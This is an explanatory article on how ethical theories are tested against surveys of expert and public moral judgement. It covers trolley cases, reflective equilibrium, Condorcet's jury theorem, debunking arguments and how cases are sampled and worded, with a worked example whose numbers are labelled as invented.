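# Testing ethical theories against surveys of expert and public moral judgement

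## What it means to test an ethical theory against people's judgements

An ethical theory is a general account of what makes acts right or wrong, and it yields verdicts about particular situations. For example, utilitarianism, the view that the right act is the one that produces the most good overall, implies that a person should break a promise whenever breaking it would do even slightly more good than keeping it. People who have never read any ethics also reach verdicts about broken promises. Testing a theory against people's judgements means collecting such verdicts, usually by survey, and measuring how closely the theory's verdicts match them. Philosophers, psychologists and computer scientists all do this for different purposes, and they disagree about how much a close match matters.

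A *moral judgement* is a person's verdict that an act, a person or a state of affairs is right, wrong, acceptable, better or worse. It is a *considered judgement* if the person is calm, well informed and has no personal stake, which are conditions that plausibly favour accuracy. A *case* is the situation that the person judges, usually described in a few sentences but sometimes shown on film. An *ethical model* is anything that takes the description of a case and returns a moral verdict, whether it is a philosopher's theory made precise, a psychologist's account of how people judge or a trained computer program. The *target* is the number or distribution that a researcher computes from people's judgements of a case and compares with the model's output.

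In *Moral Overfitting*, the philosopher Audrey Powers describes a moral model as something that takes descriptive facts about a case and returns predictions about moral facts. Descriptive facts are those a person can state without moral words, such as how many people are on a track and who can reach a switch. A moral law, on the usual conception, helps to make an act wrong, whereas a model only predicts that the act is wrong, so someone can use a model without taking it for the whole truth. Powers's example is a utilitarian who believes that the right act is the one with the best actual results. Nobody can foresee all the results, so this utilitarian may use a rival principle, that the right act is the one with the best foreseeable results, as a model that will mostly give the correct answer.

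Powers acknowledges that such predictions are difficult to check, but sets the problem aside. No one can check them against the moral facts the way a forecaster can check a prediction of cloud by looking at the sky. Survey research uses people's judgements instead, and philosophers dispute whether those judgements are a suitable substitute.

### The trolley cases

Many of the field's examples come from one family of cases, which Philippa Foot started in 1967 and Judith Jarvis Thomson extended in 1976 and 1985. In *switch*, a runaway trolley is about to kill five people on the track ahead, and a bystander can divert it onto a side track, where it will kill one. In *footbridge*, the bystander stands on a bridge beside a man and can stop the trolley only by pushing him into its path. *Loop* is like *switch*, except that the side track curves back to the main line, so the trolley would still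 kill the five if the one person's body did not stop it. In *transplant*, a doctor can save five patients by killing a healthy person and distributing the organs among them.

All four cases set one death against five, so a theory that counts only deaths treats them all alike. Someone who would throw the switch but would not carve up the patient needs a further principle. An obvious candidate is that it is wrong to use a person as a means of saving others. That principle separates switch from footbridge, but it also rules out turning the trolley in loop, where the one person's body is what saves the five. Turning it there seemed to Thomson no worse than turning it in switch. Much ethical theory has developed this way. A philosopher proposes a principle, somebody finds a case where its implication looks wrong, and the philosopher revises it. Powers thinks this habit risks fitting principles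 too closely to their examples.

### Three questions for one set of answers

Philosophers want to know whether a normative theory is right, psychologists whether a theory describes how people actually judge, and engineers whether a program's verdicts are acceptable. Awad, Levine and colleagues (2022), in *Computational ethics*, call these fields normative, descriptive and machine ethics, and point out that each evaluates its models using a different question. For a descriptive evaluation, researchers test whether a model predicts human judgements in new cases, while for a normative one they consider whether a machine performs as it should, or whether the human choices are themselves biased.

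Awad and colleagues' example of kidney exchange shows how one dataset can serve psychologists, philosophers and engineers. There are always more patients than willing donors, and a program that maximises the number of transplants will often find several tied solutions, each giving kidneys to different people. To break the ties, researchers can ask members of the public which features of a patient ought to count (urgency, say, and not race), then have them choose between pairs of patients to work out how much weight they give each feature. A psychologist would use these weights to predict choices between new pairs, and would judge the model by whether the predictions came true. A philosopher would ask whether people are right to count those features. An engineer must also consider what happens when the program runs. Awad and colleagues imagine a program that gives priority to patients in better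 general health. It might match the public's choices perfectly and still be a bad program to install, because it would disadvantage poorer patients, who tend to have more illnesses besides kidney failure.

A rule can also match public judgement poorly and still be right. A German commission, set up in 2016 to decide on ethical principles for self-driving vehicles, prohibited the use of victims' ages in deciding whom to save. Awad and colleagues report that public opinion research found people typically willing to spare the young over the old. The rule therefore describes public opinion badly, but the commission was not trying to describe it, and a supporter of the rule can read the low score as a measure of how many people hold a prejudice about age. Repeating the survey with a larger sample would not refute that supporter.

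### From "what we really think" to the survey

Philosophers appealed to people's moral judgements long before anyone surveyed them. W. D. Ross (1930), in *What Makes Right Acts Right?*, rejected utilitarianism because it conflicts with "what we really think" about promises. He asked the reader to imagine two men dying together, alone, one of whom has made the other a promise. Breaking it could not damage the general practice of promising, since nobody else would ever know, but Ross thought it plain that the duty to keep it remains. He answered the objection that theory ought to correct our convictions by arguing that ethics has nothing behind them to appeal to. While a natural scientist can check common opinion against sense-experience, in ethics "the moral convictions of thoughtful and well-educated people are the data". He allowed that some of these convictions are illusory, but held that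 the only ground for rejecting one is that it conflicts with others that stand up better to reflection.

Ross was also guessing about other people's judgements, since he had not asked them. He wrote that he could not rid himself of the sense that promises bind, and "I venture to think that most people will find the same". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *William David Ross* (2010) notes that he appeals in some places to the thoughtful and well-educated and in others to the "plain man". If the two groups judge differently, he cannot fault a rival theory for conflicting with the plain man's views while reserving the right to revise those views himself. Survey researchers face the same problem when they choose between a sample of experts and a sample of the public.

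In *Outline of a Decision Procedure for Ethics*, John Rawls (1951) tried to say whose judgements count and when. On his account, a competent judge has at least normal intelligence, knows what an average person can reasonably know about the world and the facts of the case, reasons with an open mind and an awareness of his own biases, and can imagine other people's interests as if they were his own. Rawls deliberately left the judge's opinions out of the definition. If competence meant accepting certain principles, it would be circular to cite the agreement of competent judges as support for those principles.

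Even a competent judge can judge badly when frightened or bribed, so Rawls added conditions on the judgements. The judge must be safe from the consequences of the verdict and have nothing to gain from it. The case must involve a real conflict of interests, and the judge must have inquired into the facts and heard the parties. He must feel certain of the verdict, other competent judges must reach the same one in similar cases, and it must not come from consciously applying an ethical principle. The last condition again guards against circularity. It matters for expert samples because a utilitarian who answers a survey by working out what utilitarianism implies provides no test of utilitarianism. Most survey answers do not meet these conditions. Rawls excluded hypothetical cases altogether, preferring problems that people have met in ordinary life and had time to think about, so answers about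 runaway trolleys would not count.

Rawls then described a comparison that looks very much like scoring. A set of principles "explicates" the considered judgements if a competent person who applied the principles case by case would reach the same verdicts. He added that the principles need not cause the judgements, which separates his inquiry from psychology. Such a match was only one of four reasons for accepting a principle. The other three were that competent judges freely agree to it after open discussion, that it settles disputed and new cases to their satisfaction, and that when it conflicts with a judgement, people sometimes come to feel that the judgement was mistaken.

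This last test is an early form of reflective equilibrium, the method Rawls developed in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). A person starts from considered judgements, looks for principles that would accommodate and explain them, and revises one or the other where they conflict until they agree. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* calls this the dominant method in moral and political philosophy and distinguishes two versions. In narrow equilibrium, a person fits principles to their initial judgements with minor adjustments. In wide equilibrium, they also weigh rival principles, the arguments for and against them, and background theories from other fields, and may end up with views far from their initial judgements. However, *Reflective equilibrium* (Brun, Betz and Beisbart, 2025) remarks that very few people have tried to work the method out in detail.

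Surveys entered this tradition around 2000 with experimental philosophy, a movement whose members put philosophers' cases to ordinary people and counted the answers. In one of the best-known studies, from 2003, Joshua Knobe described a company chairman who adopts a profitable policy without caring about its effect on the environment. When the effect was harmful, most respondents judged that he had brought it about intentionally, but when it was beneficial, most judged that he had not. A philosopher working alone might have missed this asymmetry or attributed it to his own peculiarities. Awad and colleagues now propose a computational reflective equilibrium, in which the principles are expressed in logic, mathematics or code, and the judgements are statistics from representative samples of experts and the public. When principles and judgements conflict, somebody still has to decide which to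 revise. A survey supplies the judgements at the start of this process, but respondents who answer only once have not gone through the rest of it.

### One case from start to finish

A small example with invented numbers shows the whole procedure. It uses two theories, both cruder than any a philosopher would defend. According to *fewest deaths*, an act is permissible if no alternative would leave fewer people dead. According to *never kill*, an act is impermissible if it kills someone, whatever it prevents.

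The researcher first chooses which claim to test. She could test whether the fewest-deaths theory is correct, whether it predicts the judgements of Canadian adults, or whether Canadian adults would accept the verdicts of a program that applies it. She should write down the claim before any answers arrive, because afterwards it is easy to drift towards whichever claim the answers suit.

Next she writes a case on which the theories disagree. She can use Switch, because fewest deaths implies that diverting the trolley is permissible and never kill implies that it is not. If the side track were empty, both theories would permit the diversion, so the answers could not favour either. She asks whether it is morally permissible to throw the switch, yes or no. Whether the bystander *must* throw it is a different question, and some people would answer yes to the first and no to the second.

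She then draws 100 adults at random from a list of all Canadian adults, and all of them reply. Eighty say yes. The standard error is the square root of 0.8 × 0.2 / 100, or 0.04, so the 95% confidence interval for the share of all Canadian adults who would say yes runs from about 72% to 88%. If she had asked 100 philosophy students instead, the arithmetic would be the same, but she could only draw a conclusion about philosophy students.

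To check reliability, she asks the same people the same question two weeks later. Seventy-five say yes both times, 15 say no both times, and 10 change their answer. Because five change in each direction, the overall share saying yes is still 80%, and the changes don't show up in it. About as many people would change their answer if everyone had a settled view and answered against it by mistake 5% of the time (2 × 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.095). Some of the ten may instead have changed their minds.

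Next she computes the target. The simplest target is the majority verdict, "permissible", but it would be the same whether the split was 80 to 20 or 51 to 49. The share who answered "permissible", 0.80, keeps more information. To score the theories against a share, she needs a *response model*, an assumption about how a theory's yes-or-no verdict turns into a predicted percentage. Here she assumes that everyone follows the theory but gives the opposite answer by mistake 5% of the time.

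| | Fewest deaths | Never kill |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict on switch | permissible | not permissible |
| Matches the majority | yes | no |
| First-round answers matched | 80 of 100 | 20 of 100 |
| Predicted share saying yes | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| Distance from the target of 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.75 |

The "fewest deaths" theory does best by every measure. But its predicted share of 95% is well outside the range of 72% to 88%, so it is not a good account of how everyone judges. It is also hard to explain the 15 people who said no twice as careless. A psychologist would conclude that the sample contains at least two ways of judging. An engineer would learn that four people in five accept the verdict, but would still have to decide what is owed to the one in five who don't. A philosopher who believes in "never kill" may accept all the figures and still say that the 80 people who accepted the verdict were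 wrong.

The result also depends heavily on asking only about switch. Suppose the same 100 people then judge footbridge, and 80 of them say that pushing the man is impermissible. Fewest deaths permits the push and matches 20 of these answers, while never kill matches 80. Over the two cases, each theory matches 100 of the 200 answers. A third theory, which allows people to divert an existing threat but not to push anyone into its path, matches 160.

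## Deciding what the judgements are evidence for

A theory that matches 160 of 200 answers is a fair first description of how Canadians judge. The match is a reason to believe the theory only if the answers are some evidence of what is right and wrong, and the survey alone cannot show whether they are. The researcher has to decide this before she draws a sample, because her answer determines whom she should ask and what a low score would mean.

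People who collect moral judgements have used them in at least four ways. Ross treated them as evidence of moral truth, and psychologists treat them as evidence of what people think. Savulescu, Gyngell and Kahane (2021), in *Collective Reflective Equilibrium in Practice (CREP) and controversial novel technologies*, also treat them as an input to a fair public decision. They argue that a policy's legitimacy in a liberal democracy depends on whether the public helped shape it, so a policy's fit with public preferences is some reason to adopt it, though other reasons can outweigh it. Designers use judgements to help decide what a machine should do. Cecchini, Pflanzer and Dubljević (2024), in *Aligning artificial intelligence with moral intuitions*, take this approach to AI systems, partly because people may refuse to use machines whose goals conflict with their moral views.

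| What the answers are evidence of | Whom to ask | What a low score suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Moral truth | People likely to judge correctly | The theory may be false |
| What people think | A representative sample of the population in question | The theory describes that population badly |
| What a fair decision should take into account | Everyone subject to the decision | A policy based on the theory lacks public support |
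| What a product should do | Its users and the people it affects | People may reject the product |

Researchers do not always make their purpose clear. *'Why Do You Ask?'*, a 2025 essay on public surveys in bioethics, sorts the possible purposes a little differently, into spotting issues, framing messages so that people comply, getting moral guidance, and making the procedure fair. A bioethicist who wants help with messages has already decided what is right and only needs to know how to present it. Earp, Lewis and colleagues (2021), in *Experimental philosophical bioethics and normative inference*, describe a field that has had two purposes from the start. Its members use psychologists' methods to find out what shapes moral judgements, and they also want to reach conclusions about what is right.

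Confusion starts when someone collects answers for one purpose and cites them for another. Suppose a hospital thinks its patients deserve a voice in who gets priority for kidneys, so it asks them whether parents of young children should, and 70% say yes. The hospital can report that it consulted its patients. To cite the result as evidence that parents deserve priority, it needs a reason to think that patients are good judges of the question.

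### What a majority can show

The number of people who share a judgement can bear on its truth if each of them is more likely to be right than wrong. The French mathematician Condorcet proved a version of this in 1785. Suppose an odd number of judges answer a yes-or-no question that has a correct answer, and each is right with the same probability *p*, independently of the others. If *p* is above one half, the majority is more likely to be right than a single judge, and its chance of being right approaches certainty as the number of judges grows. That chance approaches zero if *p* is below one half.

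If three judges are each right 55% of the time, the probability that all three are right is 0.55³, or 0.166, and the probability that exactly two are right is 3 × 0.55² × 0.45, or 0.408. The majority is therefore right about 57% of the time, only slightly more often than one judge. For 101 judges, adding the probabilities that 51 or more are right gives about 84%. For 1,001 judges, the majority is right more than 99.9% of the time. If each judge is right only 45% of the time, the majority is right about 16% of the time with 101 judges and almost never with 1,001.

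Real respondents make correlated mistakes, because they read the same wording and many of them grew up with the same religion and the same newspapers. If the correlation between any two respondents' mistakes is *r*, then *n* respondents carry about as much information as *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) independent ones. With a correlation of 0.1, 101 respondents are worth 101 / 11, or about 9, and nine independent respondents who are each right 55% of the time reach a correct majority only about 62% of the time. Asking more people hardly helps, because the formula never exceeds 1/*r*. With this correlation, even a million respondents would be worth no more than 10 independent ones.

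The survey also cannot show whether *p* is above one half. If diverting the trolley is permissible, 80% of the Canadians judged the switch case correctly, and if it is not, 20% did. The answers fit both possibilities equally well. To tell which is true, the researcher would need similar cases whose correct answers she already knew, but people who disagree about ethics would dispute those answers too.

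Savulescu and colleagues point out that beliefs in the subordinate role of women and the superiority of white people were once widespread, and in places almost universal. A larger survey at the time would only have made the wrong answer look more secure. A defender of the theorem can reply that the same people were right about much else, such as that it is wrong to kill a neighbour for his shoes, and that reformers relied on these shared judgements when they argued for change. That seems right, but it means a researcher must defend people's reliability on each kind of question separately.

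Agreement between people who live very differently is stronger evidence than agreement between neighbours. Savulescu and colleagues report that philosophers often treat an intuition as better supported when it is very widely held, even across cultures, provided nobody has shown it to be biased. (An *intuition*, in this literature, is roughly a moral judgement that a person does not hold merely because it follows from a theory.) In *Reflective Equilibrium: Individual or Public?*, the political theorist Alice Baderin (2017) cites a similar idea from the philosopher Catherine Elgin, that because people's experiences differ, a conviction they share has probably survived more challenges than one person's conviction. In the terms of the theorem, people from different cultures are less likely to make the same mistake for the same reason. But an influence on the whole human species could still lead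 everyone to make similar mistakes, and some critics of moral intuitions believe they have found one.

### Where the judgements come from

Joshua Greene and his colleagues scanned people's brains in 2001 while they thought about cases such as switch and footbridge. Footbridge engaged areas associated with emotion, while switch engaged areas associated with reasoning. Respondents who approved of pushing the man took longer to answer than those who did not. Peter Singer, a utilitarian philosopher, offered an evolutionary explanation in 2005. For most of human existence people lived in small groups and hurt each other at close quarters, by hitting, pushing and strangling, so they evolved a fast emotional reaction against such violence. Killing by diverting a trolley became possible only recently, so we have no such reaction to it. Singer concluded that there was little point in building a moral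 theory to match judgements that come from these reactions. He had already suggested in 1974 that our judgements about particular cases probably derive from discarded religions, warped views of sex, and customs that once helped groups to survive. He thought it might be best to forget those judgements and start again from something close to self-evident axioms.

In *Fresh Air?*, Tersman (2007) distinguishes two arguments here. The first is that emotion distorts moral judgement as drink distorts a man's report of a UFO. Tersman thinks this argument is weak because the research on misleading gut feelings comes from fields where answers can be checked. We can discover that a mountain guide's hunches fail him in the Australian bush, but we have no comparable way to discover that a moral judgement is false. A person may also need some empathy to notice whose interests are at stake. He thinks the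 best version of the argument appeals to the longer answering times. Respondents have to work against an automatic reaction, much as they do when the word "green" is printed in another colour and they have to name the colour of the ink, and the effort may lead them to overlook something.

Even if emotion distorts these judgements, a supporter of reflective equilibrium can exclude them. Rawls wanted considered judgements to be free of distorting influences, and his followers can add newly discovered influences to those he named. But if the researcher drops footbridge because emotion affects the answers, fewest deaths beats never kill by 80 to 20 instead of tying with it. She should therefore decide on exclusions before she knows which theory they favour.

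Tersman's other reading of Singer relies on what he calls a debunking explanation, which explains why people believe something without implying that the belief is true, or even likely. His example is the trial of a man accused of murdering the Swedish prime minister Olof Palme. Palme's widow picked the man out of a line-up, but the appeal court acquitted him because she had heard beforehand that the suspect was an alcoholic, and the other men in the line-up were police officers. She might have identified the right man, but she might well have picked him whether or not he did it, so her choice was poor evidence. Similarly, if evolution would have made us recoil from pushing the man whether or not it is wrong, our recoiling is poor evidence that it is wrong. Surveying more people would not help, because everyone would give the same answer either way.

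Singer drew a further conclusion that does not follow. He argued that it makes no moral difference whether someone is killed in a way that was possible a million years ago, and inferred that the two cases do not differ morally. Tersman points out that to "explain an intuition" can mean to explain why people believe that pushing the man is wrong or to explain why it is wrong. The age of the method may explain the belief while something else, such as using the man as a means, makes the act wrong.

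The debunking argument also threatens Singer's own starting points. He wants to keep certain "rational intuitions", such as Henry Sidgwick's axiom that one person's good matters no more, from the point of view of the universe, than anyone else's. Tersman replies that this idea has debunking explanations too. Early Christianity taught that love should extend beyond family and tribe, which helped it spread through an empire that had mixed many peoples together. People who generally look for consistency would also move from "my pain is bad" to "all pain is equally bad". Neither explanation assumes that the axiom is true. Defending any intuition against the argument would require showing that the best explanation of our having it includes its truth, as the best explanation of our seeing red usually includes a red object, light and a working eye. Tersman doubts that anyone can do this for ethics,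 though he admits that he finds the sceptical conclusion unwelcome.

If he is right, a survey cannot provide evidence that Singer's utilitarianism, or any of its rivals, is true. Surveys can still serve the other three uses, because a psychologist or a legislator can be interested in what people think regardless of why they think it. If he is wrong, and some moral judgements depend on moral facts, then a debunking explanation counts against particular judgements rather than all of them. Researchers must then look for such explanations as hard when an answer suits their theory as when it does not.

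### Whether a theory has to fit the judgements

Singer also objected that a normative theory is meant to answer the question of what we ought to do, not to explain why we think as we do about morality. Tersman's distinction meets this objection. Someone who tests a theory such as utilitarianism against the judgement that pushing the man is wrong wants the theory to explain why pushing him *is* wrong, not how the belief arose.

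The distinction raises a difficulty for surveys, though. When Thomson wrote that turning the trolley in the loop case seemed no worse than turning it in the switch case, her premise could have been the moral claim itself or the psychological fact that she and others believe it. A survey only helps to establish the psychological fact. Baderin notes Herman Cappelen's argument that philosophers do not rely on intuitions, though they often claim to, and Herok argued in 2023 that intuitions are never used as evidence in ethics. Ross is an awkward case for this view, since he called people's convictions "the data". But even if the view describes philosophers correctly, it does not show that a survey could not be evidence, because philosophers can start using new kinds of evidence, as some did with brain scans.

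*Accounting for the Data* (2014) accepts the comparison between intuitions and scientific data but argues that, once we are clear about what the data are and how a moral theory should account for them, the comparison gives more support to a rival method called practical equilibrium. On that method, a theory gains support if it approves of our having an intuition, as well as if it agrees with the intuition. A utilitarian may think that the survivor in Ross's example should break his promise to the dead man, and still be glad that people feel bound by such promises, because the feeling keeps the practice of promising alive. A simple count of matches would record only the disagreement and miss this approval. But counting the approval in the theory's favour is also flawed, since it can be useful for people to believe something false. A researcher who wants evidence of truth should probably record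 the mismatch and report the utilitarian's explanation beside it.

The comparison with science can also support a stricter rule, under which a theory need only fit the judgements that almost everyone shares. A scientific observation counts because anyone with suitable equipment can repeat it, and an intuition that a third of people lack does not seem to meet that standard. The rule also has the advantage that a theory's standing does not change whenever a narrow majority shifts. But it leaves little to test theories with. Almost everyone agrees that killing is sometimes wrong and that we should sometimes help others, but so do utilitarians, Kantians and followers of Ross. The cases that divide these theorists, such as footbridge, also divide the public.

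Baderin proposes a less drastic way to deal with disagreement. She would start with the majority's judgement, and the more people dissent from it, the less weight she would give it against a plausible principle. She also reports an objection to requiring public agreement at the start. Norman Daniels, who developed the idea of wide reflective equilibrium, argues that the inquiry should arrive at such agreement later, if at all.

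Savulescu and colleagues warn against confusing facts with values. "80% of Canadians judge it permissible" does not entail "it is permissible", just as a thermometer reading does not entail a temperature. Both inferences also require that the instrument is reliable in the conditions where it is used. We can support that premise for a thermometer by comparing it with other instruments and with melting ice. For moral judgement, as Ross recognised, we have only other moral judgements to compare with, though we can add the arguments about their origins.

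### Whose equilibrium it is

In the usual version of reflective equilibrium, the judgements belong to one person. Daniels describes it as a search for coherence among beliefs "held by a particular person", and Rawls wrote in *A Theory of Justice* that only the views of the author and the reader counted for the purposes of that book. A survey could still prompt someone using this method to reconsider her own view, as a colleague's objection might, but it would not supply the judgements that her theory has to fit.

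Baderin thinks this position is unstable. Philosophers who hold it often accept that people should compare results after each has reached their own equilibrium. But nobody fully reaches one, and when two people discover that they disagree, they will want to know which judgement or principle is responsible. To find out, they use each other's judgements, so they are already carrying out reflective equilibrium together.

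Jonathan Wolff and Avner de-Shalit are at the other extreme. For their book *Disadvantage* (2007), they interviewed disadvantaged people and professionals working with them. They called their method public reflective equilibrium, in which interviewees contribute both principles and judgements. Baderin objects that most people do not have principles of the kind philosophers discuss, and that their abstract and concrete views often conflict. In a study by Christopher Freiman and Shaun Nichols, people rejected the principle that a lucky talent can make someone deserve more, but tended to say that a more talented person deserved more in a concrete example. Baderin also observes that Wolff and de-Shalit mostly fitted what they heard into their existing framework. The interviews added one item to their list of valuable human capabilities, the ability to communicate in the local language.

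Baderin proposes taking judgements about cases from the public and leaving the principles, and the work of reconciling the two, to the philosopher. (David Miller, a political theorist, proposed nearly the reverse, taking principles from the public and giving less weight to its reactions to cases.) Her main argument develops Rawls's worry about circularity. Rawls excluded judgements that come from consciously applying a principle, but a philosopher who has defended a principle for twenty years may apply it without noticing. Scientists face the same problem when they classify observations, and they solve it by using coders who do not know the hypothesis. The public can do that job in ethics. Baderin's argument would be much weaker if training also made philosophers better judges, which is a separate question.

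Her argument also doesn't establish the independence between judgements that a jury theorist wants. People who have never read moral philosophy are free of its influence, but a shared religion or evolved reaction may still influence their judgements in the same way.

### Combining survey answers with theory

Collective Reflective Equilibrium in Practice, the method that Savulescu and colleagues propose, uses survey answers to help make policy. They reject the idea of simply following the public, which could license prejudice against minorities. They also reject the idea of ignoring it, because moral theories disagree, and because most or all theories themselves depend on intuitions, often those of a few unusual people. Their method begins with screening. The researchers check that answers do not change with the order or irrelevant wording of the questions, that respondents understood the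 case and had time to think, and that the sample reflects the whole population. Where they can, they compare answers with behaviour. Savulescu and colleagues cite surveys in which fewer than 45% of pregnant women expected to end a pregnancy after a diagnosis of Down syndrome, whereas over 90% of women who receive the diagnosis do so. (Women who choose to have the test may of course differ from those who only answer the question.)

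In the next stage, policymakers and other deliberators compare the surviving judgements with the main ethical theories. The more theories a judgement fits, the stronger the case for letting it shape policy. Savulescu and colleagues try this on an online survey about whom a self-driving car should spare. Respondents preferred to save the greater number. Utilitarians would do the same, and so would contractualists, who ask what we would choose if we did not know which person we would be. A strict egalitarian might toss a coin instead, but in another study only 2 of 109 people chose to do that when they could save either one life or five. The preference for saving more people therefore survives. Respondents also preferred to save women over men, but none of the theories supports that preference, so it drops out. The status of a public preference for saving non-disabled people remains undecided,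 because it depends partly on a factual dispute about how disability affects well-being.

The verdicts depend on how one counts theories. This example used three families of theory, and a committee could change the result by adding two more versions of Kantianism, without any new argument. Savulescu and colleagues also admit that they have no set procedure for handling a popular judgement that some theories support and others reject. Nor can a researcher use the method to test the theories themselves. It removes judgements that most theories reject, so the theories would score well on those that remain.

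The computational reflective equilibrium of Awad and colleagues is better suited to testing, because it leaves both principles and judgements open to revision. Researchers run a formal principle on a series of real and invented cases, measure its accuracy, its bias and the kinds of error it makes, and repeat the tests after each revision. If the public and the experts disagree, Awad and colleagues suggest that information may sometimes bring them together, since few people know how unpleasant kidney dialysis is or how long a patient can live on it. They also suggest aiming at what the public *would* believe without ignorance, confusion or bias. This target is partly a prediction, because nobody has actually given the answer, and a critic can reasonably ask how the researcher knows what a better-informed public would think.

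Cecchini and colleagues complain that earlier methods of this sort do not specify which beliefs to collect or how to remove bias from them. In their hybrid method, researchers collect intuitions, which Cecchini and colleagues define more narrowly than Tersman does, as moral judgements that people make quickly and effortlessly and hold with confidence. Confident judgements tend to be more stable over time. Experimenters can reduce bias by drawing people's attention to how a question is framed, telling them that the issue is controversial, or showing them images that contradict a stereotype. Ethicists and psychologists then look for reasons that would justify the intuitions. Some conflicts will remain in which both sides are unbiased and have good reasons. Cecchini and colleagues would leave these to politics, including the disagreement over whether self-driving technology should mainly serve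 public transport or private owners.

The emphasis on quick answers is hard to combine with the methods above. Rawls wanted people to have thought about a case, and Savulescu and colleagues want respondents to have ample time to reflect. A person who recoils from pushing the man but approves of it ten minutes later would give opposite answers in a quick survey and a reflective one. Debiasing also requires the experimenter to decide which attitudes are biases, and Cecchini and colleagues acknowledge that this assumes certain moral norms, such as respect for human dignity. They want to collect the best of people's moral views and do not claim to record those views neutrally. Debiased answers may be better evidence of moral truth, if the experimenter is right about the biases, but they are worse evidence of what the population ordinarily thinks. A researcher who wants both kinds of evidence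 can ask the question before and after the debiasing and keep both sets of answers.

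## Choosing and wording the cases

A researcher can ask about only a few of the countless cases she could describe. Adding the footbridge case to the switch case turned a clear win for the fewest-deaths view into a tie, and adding other cases could move the result again in either direction.

### Cases are a sample too

In statistics, a researcher treats a factor as *fixed* if she wants to draw conclusions only about the particular items she used, and as *random* if those items stand for others she might have used instead. Psychologists nearly always treat respondents as random, because they want to learn about more people than the ones they tested. *Treating stimuli as a random factor in social psychology* (2012) points out that they seldom do the same with the stories or pictures they show respondents, despite warnings going back to 1973. They then report a result about a whole category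 of stories or pictures when their calculation only supports one about the items they used.

Suppose the researcher wants to know whether people judge pushing someone more harshly than diverting a threat. She writes two cases of each kind, 100 people rate all four from 1 to 10, and the diverting cases score 1.5 points higher on average. Cases of the same kind also differ from each other. Say their average ratings vary with a standard deviation σ_c of 1 point, and individual reactions to a particular case vary by a further σ_e of 2 points. With *k* cases of each kind and *n* respondents, the standard error of the difference is

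√(2σ_c²/*k* + 2σ_e²/*kn*)

If she treats the cases as fixed, she leaves out the first term. The standard error is then 0.2, and a difference of 1.5 looks far too large to be due to chance. With the first term included, the standard error is 1.02, and the difference could easily be due to her choice of cases. Ten thousand respondents would only reduce the standard error to 1.00, because *n* does not appear in the first term. Writing 20 cases of each kind for the original 100 people would reduce it to 0.32. She doesn't have to guess the two standard deviations. If she has enough cases, she can fit a mixed model, a regression that estimates the variation between respondents and between cases together.

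A few badly chosen cases can even make an effect appear where there is none. Tersman thought Singer's argument got its best support from the longer answering times in Greene's 2001 study. Brain scans are too noisy for comparing just two cases, so Greene and his colleagues used one set of dilemmas resembling footbridge and another resembling switch. They had to guess what made footbridge special, and settled on serious bodily harm to a particular person or group that does not come from deflecting an existing threat. Some stories that fit this description gave no good reason for the harm, so people condemned it quickly.

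An invented example shows how such stories can mislead. Suppose 100 people judge ten real dilemmas, half of them approve each time, and every answer takes six seconds. They also judge five stories about pointless harm, which they all condemn in four seconds. Approvals still average six seconds, but disapprovals now average five, because half of them come from the easy stories. McGuire and colleagues separated the real dilemmas from the rest and found no difference in answering times. In *Dual-Process Morality and the Personal/Impersonal Distinction*, Greene (2009) conceded that the original effect was an artefact. He still holds that approving of harm in real dilemmas takes more controlled thought, partly because of a 2008 experiment in which a distracting task slowed approvals but not disapprovals. That experiment used only dilemmas that divide people, and the result also held in an analysis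 by item. Anyone repeating Tersman's version of the argument should use this later evidence.

A researcher can also find a real effect but misidentify its cause. Wells and Windschitl, in *Stimulus Sampling and Social Psychological Experimentation*, emphasise that using too few stimuli threatens construct validity, the extent to which an experiment varies what the researcher thinks it varies. If the footbridge case is her only case of pushing, she cannot tell whether respondents dislike pushing or doubt that one man's body would stop a trolley.

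She can't draw cases at random in the way she drew Canadians, because there is no list of all moral cases. When she treats them as random, she generalises to further cases of the kind that she would write. She can widen that range by asking several people to write cases, including some who do not know which theory she favours. (Powers also proposes a rule for selecting them.)

### Dilemmas, everyday cases and factorial designs

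Philosophers' dilemmas separate theories well because philosophers wrote them to do so, but researchers often draw large conclusions from a handful of them. Kansas State University's *Statistics of moral commitments*, an undated page about one survey, turns answers to such dilemmas into scores for the principles that respondents implicitly follow. It measures agreement with the doctrine of double effect, which holds that intending a harm is worse than foreseeing it, by subtracting one answer from another. The score for believing that doing harm is worse than allowing it comes from a single question, so a respondent who gave the same answer for another reason would get the same score.

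Everyday cases are closer to the problems Rawls had in mind, but the theories often agree about them. If a driver speeds up to beat a red light and nobody dies, "fewest deaths" and "never kill" both permit it, so the answers cannot favour either theory. Everyday stories also contain incidental detail that could affect the answers. *Moral Judgments Depend on Information Presentation* strictly controls such detail in its 64 stories. In some, nobody is hurt. In the others, the harm is always a physical injury that one person causes another by acting, without touching them. The person who acts never gains from the result. Both people have the same gender, and their names are about equally common in Belgium. These restrictions rule out many rival explanations, but the stories therefore provide no evidence about theft or failing to help.

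In a *factorial vignette design*, the researcher writes one story with replaceable parts and varies each part independently. *Reasoning supports forgiving accidental harms* gives an example in which Matilda sees a child about to dive into the shallow end of a swimming pool. A label on the side makes her believe it is the deep end. She walks by without saying anything, and the child breaks his neck. Changing Matilda's belief and the outcome separately gives 2 × 2 = 4 versions. To measure the effect of the belief, the researcher averages responses to the two versions in which she believes the end is shallow and subtracts the average for the two in which she believes it is deep. Each average includes one harmless and one harmful outcome, so the outcomes balance.

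In a factorial design, the number of versions doubles with every feature that has two values, so ten features would need 1,024 versions, and some combinations make no sense. The design also doesn't broaden the sample of stories, because four versions of the swimming pool case all use the same basic story.

### The Agent-Deed-Consequence model

The Agent-Deed-Consequence model, proposed by Veljko Dubljević and Eric Racine in 2014, is a psychological theory of how people make quick moral judgements. It holds that people combine their evaluations of a person's character and intentions (the agent), what the person does (the deed) and what results (the consequence). Each component corresponds to a family of ethical theories. Virtue ethics concentrates on character, deontology on acts that duty requires or forbids, and consequentialism, of which utilitarianism is the best-known form, on results.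 The model predicts that making any one component good instead of bad will raise people's ratings. A researcher can test this with eight versions of a story, one for each combination of good and bad components. The test is fairly easy to pass because the prediction doesn't specify how much each component counts.

Dubljević, Sattler and Racine (2018), in *Deciphering moral intuition*, ran the first direct test. They wrote seven stories and kept two. They dropped one because four experts found it implausible, and two others because 18 interviewees kept asking for clarification. Two more failed a check on whether rewording a component changed how people evaluated it.

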